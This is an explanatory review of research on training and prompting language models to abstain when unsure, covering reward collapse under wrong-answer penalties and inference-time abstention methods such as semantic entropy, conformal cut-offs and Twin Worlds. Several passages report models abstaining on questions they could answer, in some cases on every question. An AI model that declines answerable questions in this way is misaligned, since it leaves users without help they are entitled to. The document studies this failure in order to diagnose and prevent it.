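A three-way reward can push a model into abstaining on every question, even when there are many it should answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen.

Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 95% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. At λ = 3, answering earns an average of 0.8 points on an easy question and loses 1.8 on a hard one. A model that answers everything averages −0.5, and one that answers only the easy questions averages 0.4. Early in training, the model may not separate the two kinds well, so penalties for wrong answers to hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones. As it abstains more on both, its average reward rises from −0.5 towards 0, so the developer sees the reward improve even as the model answers fewer questions.

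The model then has trouble recovering, because it gets no points for right answers it doesn't give. If it answers with probability P, the push from the reward is proportional to P(1 − P), which falls from 0.25 when P is 50% to about 0.01 when P is 1%. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's pull back toward that model contains the same factor, so it fades at the same time.

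The proof applies to a simplified model in which all questions share one limited confidence signal, so it does not cover ordinary language models. The experiments suggest that the mechanism still matters for them. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions that it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually started answering again.

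In the separate logic-puzzle experiment, the λ = 20 model abstained on every puzzle and scored 0, although the λ = 10 model would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle under the same penalty. Abstaining on everything was therefore a training failure rather than a sensible response to the higher penalty. The λ = 10 model nearly failed in the same way. It abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at step 80, but on only about 10% by step 300.

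Near-total abstention can also be correct. When *Honesty over Accuracy* trained a small model on medical questions at λ = 10, the model abstained on 99.6% of them. The threshold for answering was 91%, and no version of the model was right more than 87% of the time on the questions it answered. A developer has to know how accurate a model's withheld answers would have been before deciding whether near-total abstention is a mistake.

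Two methods try to prevent collapse by changing the reward for abstaining from question to question. *CalibraRL* (2026) uses the model's other attempts at the same question to estimate the probability that its answers are right less than half the time. With two right answers and four wrong ones, that probability is about 77%, so abstaining earns a positive reward. With four right and two wrong, the reward would be negative. If every attempt is an abstention, there are no answers to estimate from, so every attempt gets a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The method may therefore keep a model from abstaining on everything, but it can't correct a model that already does. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, also ties the reward to the success rate on each question, and subtracts a further penalty that it adjusts during training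 to discourage collapse.

Che and colleagues prefer to remove abstention from training, which prevents the model from learning to abstain on everything. The model always answers and reports its confidence, under a reward much like RLCR's. After deployment, software applies a threshold to that confidence to decide when to abstain.

Abstain-R1 has a different weakness in that it requires training questions labelled as unanswerable. When Liang and colleagues left these out, the model abstained on only 4.4% of the unanswerable test questions, fewer than before training. Shi and colleagues also need such questions for their mixed training data. TruthRL, Reinforced Hesitation and RLCR need only an answer key. But a three-way reward does not distinguish a question the model finds hard from one that has no answer, so the model cannot learn to tell the user which it is.

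Every method works best on questions similar to its training data. Abstain-R1 raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 59 percentage points on its own test, but by only 10 and 9 points on two outside tests. RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 on unfamiliar kinds of question, which was less than half the 0.46 of the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. After training on factual questions, TruthRL abstained on 2.7% of school mathematics problems and got 12.7% wrong, but its accuracy did not fall and it avoided the mass abstention seen with R-Tuning.

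Reinforced Hesitation did better on a smaller shift, from brief medical questions to long case descriptions. When the λ = 5 model answered, it was right 87% of the time on the brief questions and 86% on the long ones, but it answered only 7% of the brief questions and 6% of the long ones.

### What developers disclose

All of these experiments use small open models. Companies publish much less about how they train their largest models than about what they want those models to do.

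OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Ranking no answer above a wrong one implies a penalty for errors. But because the ranking has no numbers, it is consistent with any threshold above 0% for how sure a model should be before it answers.

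In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, Anthropic asks the model to hold calibrated uncertainty, to acknowledge when it doesn't know something, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. This aim is closer to that of RLCR than to that of a three-way reward, since a model can meet it by giving a doubtful answer and saying how doubtful it is. The constitution doesn't set a threshold for abstaining or specify what reward, if any, Anthropic attaches to a wrong answer.

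For Google, the evidence is mostly its models' results. Gemini 4 Argon's low error rate and frequent abstention on AA-Omniscience could come from a three-way reward with a high penalty, fine-tuning on examples, or a confidence threshold applied when the model answers, and the scores don't show which. *Honesty over Accuracy* notes that the reward functions of frontier reasoning models are undocumented, citing OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without that documentation, outsiders can see that some large models abstain much more often than before, but cannot tell which of these methods, if any, was responsible.

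## How abstention can be decided when the model answers

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still control which of its answers reach the user. The easiest way is to change the prompt, for example with AbstentionBench's system prompt or stated penalties, but the model still decides whether to abstain. Alternatively, software can measure a signal, such as disagreement among several answers to the same question, and return "I don't know" when the signal crosses a cut-off.

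### Agreement among several answers

Because language models sample their words, the same question can get different answers. The answers tend to agree when the model has learned the fact and vary when it is guessing, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure this variation by sampling ten answers and grouping those with the same meaning. Two answers share a group if a second model finds that each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.

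If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy, in the simple form that *HalluScan* (2026) gives, is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

Suppose someone asks when a small town's bridge opened. Six of the ten answers mean 1931, three mean 1932 and one means 1929. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. With a cut-off of 0.7, the software abstains on the bridge.

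Now suppose the model has learned the wrong year from a popular website and answers 1913 all ten times. The entropy is 0, so the software lets the answer through. The same thing can happen when a question lacks necessary information. If the model always assumes that Jenny's pizza had 12 slices, it will answer every time that three are left.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on older open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Across 30 combinations of model and task, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one 79% of the time on average. The figure was 69% for an entropy that ignores meaning, and 70% for a method that uses the model's own probability that its answer is true. They acknowledge that their method does not help with consistent errors. That limit may matter more now, because *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that inconsistent errors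 become much rarer in larger models, while consistent ones stay as common or become more common.

Long answers cause a related problem. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims in long responses from four small Qwen3 models. In runs of consecutive false claims, entropy was about 30% lower for the later claims than for the first. The later claims were nearly four times as numerous, so most of the false claims had the weaker signal.

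Relying on agreement between samples can also cause over-abstention. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the software put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely invention. The same would happen with a question that has several right answers, such as a request to name a European capital.

Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing their meanings adds more. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computation with a Bayesian estimate of the entropy, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) replaces repeated sampling with a classifier that uses the model's internal activity as input.

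### Choosing a cut-off that limits errors

The cut-off of 0.7 was arbitrary. Conformal abstention instead sets the cut-off using a calibration set of questions with known answers, held out from training. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) take the model's most probable answer, sample ten more, and ask the model how many match the first. The number of matches, from 0 to 10, is the score.

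Let n be the number of calibration questions and α the highest acceptable error rate. For each possible cut-off c, let W(c) be the number of questions that the system would answer wrongly if it answered only at scores of c or above. The method uses the lowest c for which

(W(c) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next question will produce an error. Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and the target α is 10%.

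| Cut-off c | Questions answered | Wrong answers W(c) | (W(c) + 1) / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 30 | 31% |
| 4 | 82 | 17 | 18% |
| 7 | 60 | 9 | 10% |
| 9 | 45 | 5 | 6% |

Of these four cut-offs, 7 is the lowest that meets the target. A target of 5% requires at least 19 calibration questions. With fewer, no cut-off meets the target even if W is zero, so the system must always abstain.

The guarantee is that the chance of a wrong answer to a new question is at most α, and it is easy to read too much into this. It counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, abstentions included. In the example, 9 of the 60 submitted answers are wrong, which is 15%. It also holds on average over possible calibration sets, so one unlucky set can produce a cut-off that is too low. (Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give stricter versions that hold with high probability.)

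The calibration answers also have to be graded correctly. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used a model to judge whether answers to a set of questions about the timing of events matched the key, and they estimated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one.

Above all, the guarantee requires new questions to come from the same population as the calibration questions. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) moved calibrated cut-offs from one dataset to another, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A company that calibrates on trivia has no guarantee for medical questions. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops this requirement by adjusting the system as feedback on its answers arrives. Its method guarantees only that the average excess over the target shrinks with time,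 so early users may see more errors.

When the conditions held, the method met its target. With a target of 10% and 3,200 calibration questions about the timing of events, a Gemini Pro model answered 6.5% of the test questions wrongly and abstained on 11%. Matching worked considerably better on these questions than using the probability of the answer's text, which falls as answers get longer. The two methods did about equally well on short trivia answers.

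Calibration cannot improve the signal it uses. If a model is wrong with full agreement on 12% of questions, no cut-off on agreement can bring errors below 12% unless the system always abstains. Even with a perfect signal, meeting an error target can require abstention. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a result by Kotte that if a model is wrong on a share μ of questions, and at most a share α of its submitted answers may be wrong, it must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions. A model that is wrong 30% of the time must therefore abstain on at least 22% of questions to meet a 10% target.

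### Checking each part of a claim

Unlike these signals, the method in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) uses the evidence. A language model splits a scientific claim into conditions that must all hold and marks the critical ones. A small separate model then estimates the probability that each sentence of the evidence implies or contradicts each condition. Fixed thresholds on the highest of these probabilities determine whether a condition is labelled "supported", "contradicted" or "missing".

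Suppose a claim says that a drug lowers blood pressure in children, but the evidence covers only adults. The evidence supports the condition that the drug lowers blood pressure, but the condition about children has no evidence. The system labels a claim "refuted" if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, "supported" if it supports all of them, and "not enough information" otherwise, so it rightly declines to judge this claim. For yes-or-no questions, however, the system answers "yes" if at least one condition is supported and none is contradicted. It would therefore answer "yes" on the same evidence if asked whether the drug lowers blood pressure in children.

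A second rule can withhold the verdict based on the system's confidence in it. The system measures its confidence in each critical condition as the gap between the condition's strongest support and its strongest contradiction, then uses the largest gap as its confidence in the whole verdict. This is questionable because one well-supported condition can give the verdict high confidence even when the other conditions have no evidence.

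The results are weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, accuracy was about 40% whichever of six language models did the splitting. Without the evidence check, the system always answered "not enough information", and accuracy rose to 100%. Every claim in the test must therefore have had that label, so the full system gave an unjustified verdict on about 60% of them. The test also could not show whether the system abstains too often, because no claim had a definite answer.

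PubMedQA consists of yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical abstracts. Accuracy ranged from 35% with GPT-5.2 to 56% with Flan-T5, a much older and smaller model. Checking each question as a whole instead of splitting it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 55%.

In experiments by Abdaljalil and colleagues, withholding the least confident fifth of the verdicts cut the error rate on SciFact from about 60% to 51%. On PubMedQA, the same step slightly raised the error rate for all six models, for example from 51.5% to 56% for GPT-4o-mini, and any benefit required withholding far more answers. These results only partly support the large reductions in error that the paper credits to abstention. The split is still useful for telling a user which part of a claim lacks evidence, but the experiments don't show that it is a good basis for deciding when to abstain.

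### Changing the names in the evidence

If someone asks who runs Procter & Gamble and the supplied passages describe only its products, a model may answer from memory. It may do so every time, so sampling repeatedly would not reveal the problem. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by replacing the names. If the passages establish the answer, it should change with the names.

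In this method, software first finds the people, organisations, places and dates in the question and passages. It replaces each name with an invented one of the same type, so a person might become Elian Voss and a company Verathen Group, and shifts dates by up to ten years. Each name gets its own replacement, which is used throughout, so the relations between the names stay intact and the software can reverse the change. The model answers the altered question, and the software changes any invented name in the answer back to the original.

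Suppose a passage says that Ana Ruiz founded a company. The altered version replaces the names, so it says that Elian Voss founded Verathen Group. The model answers "Elian Voss", which translates back to Ana Ruiz and matches the original answer. If the passage never named the founder, the altered version contains no familiar company name that could help the model recall one, and the model will often reply that there is no information.

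The software makes three altered versions, or worlds, and computes

s = (number of worlds whose translated answer matches the original) / 3.

The system returns the original answer if s ≥ 0.60, which requires at least two matches out of three. In one of the paper's cases, a passage says that the footballer Gareth Bale spent much of his career as a winger, and the question asks what position he played in his final season. With his real name, the model answered "winger" all five times. With invented names, it answered "winger" once and "no information" twice, so s was 0.33 and the system abstained.

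This fits what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name suppressed the features that make the model decline to answer. Consistent with this, when Nguyen and colleagues used well-known names from Wikipedia as replacements instead of invented ones, performance fell more than after any other change they made to the method.

The table shows their results for GPT-5.1. FaithEval contains only questions that the passages don't answer, and MIRAGE only answerable ones. FEVER is a fact-checking set with both.

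| Method | Abstained, FaithEval (%) | Abstained, MIRAGE (%) | Correct, FEVER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 5.1 | 0.6 | 62.6 |
| Prompt that encourages abstention | 38.7 | 5.8 | 40.0 |
| Agreement among samples | 16.4 | 1.8 | 58.7 |
| Model that scores whether the evidence is sufficient | 70.7 | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| Twin Worlds | 70.1 | 0.5 | 65.5 |

Twin Worlds detected about as many unanswerable questions as the sufficiency scorer while declining almost none of the answerable ones. However, it may over-abstain more often than this suggests. When people judged 200 questions from MIRAGE and a similar set, HotpotQA, the method's judgments differed from theirs on 14% of the questions they considered answerable. This is hard to reconcile with abstention rates of 0.5% and 0.3% on the two sets, and the true rate may depend heavily on which questions a test includes.

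Nguyen and colleagues also collected 200 unanswerable questions on which both agreement and the sufficiency scorer favoured answering. Twin Worlds abstained on 71% of them, compared with 9% and 11% for those two methods. The gap exaggerates Twin Worlds' advantage because the questions were chosen from those on which the other two methods tended to fail. But the 71% does show that Twin Worlds detects some unanswerable questions that the others miss.

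Twin Worlds needs named entities to replace, so it can do little with the pizza problem, where changing Jenny's name doesn't affect the missing number of slices.

### Stopping when the reasoning shows doubt

Reasoning models often write that something is missing and then answer anyway. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, use those remarks as a signal to stop the model. They compiled 102 phrases, such as "cannot determine" and "missing information", by comparing reasoning on solvable and unsolvable school mathematics problems. Software counts the phrases every 250 tokens and stops the model if there are too many. The model can then abstain or ask the user for the missing fact.

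They define "too many" in two ways, both calibrated only on solvable problems. The first, called Renewal, compares the count N after t tokens with the usual rate. If the average gap between phrases is m tokens, with standard deviation v, it computes

Z = (N − t/m) / √(t·v²/m³).

Suppose m and v are both 500. After 2,000 tokens, the expected count is 4 and the denominator is 2, so a count of 12 phrases gives Z = (12 − 4)/2 = 4. With eight checks and a target of 5% false stops, the cut-off is about 2.5. Z is above the cut-off, so the software stops the model.

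The second, Maxwise, is a conformal rule. For each calibration problem, it records the highest density of phrases at any check. With 200 problems and the same 5% target, it uses the 191st smallest of these maxima as the cut-off. The probability of stopping on a new solvable problem is then at most 5%, again if the problem comes from the same population.

Xie and colleagues deliberately broke that condition by calibrating on school mathematics and also testing on other datasets. The figures are averages over 12 open reasoning models.

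| Test set | Abstained without the rule, unanswerable (%) | Renewal: stopped, answerable / unanswerable (%) | Maxwise: stopped, answerable / unanswerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM-MC) | 6.8 | 3.8 / 69.8 | 5.4 / 70.9 |
| Short word problems (UMWP) | 9.0 | 2.9 / 46.8 | 5.5 / 48.7 |
| Competition maths (MiP) | 1.1 | 1.1 / 71.2 | 3.2 / 73.4 |
| Advanced maths (MMLU) | 0.5 | 0.8 / 66.4 | 2.6 / 75.3 |
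| Graduate science (GPQA) | 0.1 | 1.4 / 24.9 | 2.6 / 32.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.9 | 4.8 / 24.6 | 6.0 / 31.3 |

False stops stayed rare even on unfamiliar questions. Detection of unanswerable questions was lower on short word problems, where models often finished before the first check, and much lower on science. Some of the misses on science may not have been failures, because deleting a question's background does not always make it unanswerable. For example, one question lists four tests for a breast lump, and a reader can tell without the patient's history that only the biopsy would confirm cancer.

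The phrases also generalized better than internal activity did. Xie and colleagues trained probes like those of Liu and colleagues on school mathematics. The probes wrongly stopped the model on 3% to 7% of solvable problems similar to the training ones, but on 31% to 44% of those in the competition and advanced sets.

Phrase counting turns a model's written doubts into abstentions, so it addresses failures of expression. It cannot detect the problem when a model silently assumes 12 slices, because there are no phrases of doubt to count.

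### Stopping when success looks unlikely

A model can also be working on a perfectly answerable problem and getting nowhere. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, give a right answer a reward of 1, a wrong one 0, and stopping a fixed reward r between them. Let V be the expected reward from continuing after the tokens written so far. With these rewards, V is simply the probability that the final answer will be right, and the rule is

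abstain as soon as V < r.

This is the same confidence threshold, with t = r, but the software applies it at every token. If r is 0.3 and V starts at 0.6, the model continues. If a bad algebraic step then lowers V to 0.1, the model stops instead of finishing a solution that will probably be wrong.

Davidov and colleagues prove that if V is known exactly, the rule never earns less on average than always answering, but it can still stop too soon. Suppose V is 0.2 and the next step will show whether the approach works, changing V to 1 with 20% probability or to 0 otherwise. Stopping now earns 0.3. Taking one more step and stopping only if the approach fails earns an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. The proof that the rule beats a check at a fixed later position therefore needs an extra condition, for instance that solutions that look hopeless do not recover.

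To estimate V in practice, the researchers trained a small network on the model's internal activity to predict, at every position in a solution, whether the final answer would be right. They tested two older models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On competition problems, Phi-3 got 16% right without abstaining. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best rule that decided before the model began or at a fixed point. For Qwen, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best such rule.

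Abstaining on 90% of problems discards many correct answers. On school mathematics, where the models were already right 87% or 88% of the time, abstaining on 10% of problems raised accuracy on the rest to 92%, so roughly four or five of every ten abstentions discarded a correct answer. Davidov and colleagues didn't test problems with missing facts, so it is unknown whether the estimate would fall when a problem has no answer.

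### Which method suits which gap

No study has run all of these methods on the same questions, so their error rates are not directly comparable. It is easier to compare the resources each method needs and the kinds of error it misses.

| Method | Cost per question | What it detects | What escapes | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | About ten answers, plus comparisons | Guesses that vary | Repeated errors and assumptions | When right answers differ in detail |
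| Conformal cut-off | That of the underlying score | Whatever the score detects | Whatever the score misses | Rises as the error target gets stricter |
| Checking conditions | One call to split the claim, then many small comparisons | Parts of a claim without evidence | Support or conflict spread over several sentences | Not measurable on SciFact |
| Twin Worlds | Four answers instead of one | Answers from memory that the passages don't support | Gaps unrelated to names | 0.3% to 14% |
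| Counting phrases of doubt | Negligible, and saves tokens | Gaps that the reasoning mentions | Unmentioned gaps | About 1% to 6% |
| Estimating success | Negligible, and saves tokens | Problems the model will probably fail | Confident errors | Set by the reward for stopping |

For GPT-5.1, Twin Worlds took 3.8 seconds per question, compared with 1.6 for a single answer and 17.9 for the sufficiency scorer. Phrase counting cut token use on unanswerable mathematics problems by 38% to 70%, but it requires the provider to show the model's reasoning. Estimating success requires access to the model's internal activity, which rules out many commercial models.

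Systems that answer from retrieved documents would benefit most from Twin Worlds, and systems that solve word problems would benefit most from counting phrases. Agreement suits questions answered from memory, provided that the model's errors vary. Running two methods and abstaining when either signals a gap would detect more gaps but also produce more false alarms. If each method independently led the system to decline 5% of answerable questions, using both would lead it to decline 9.75%.
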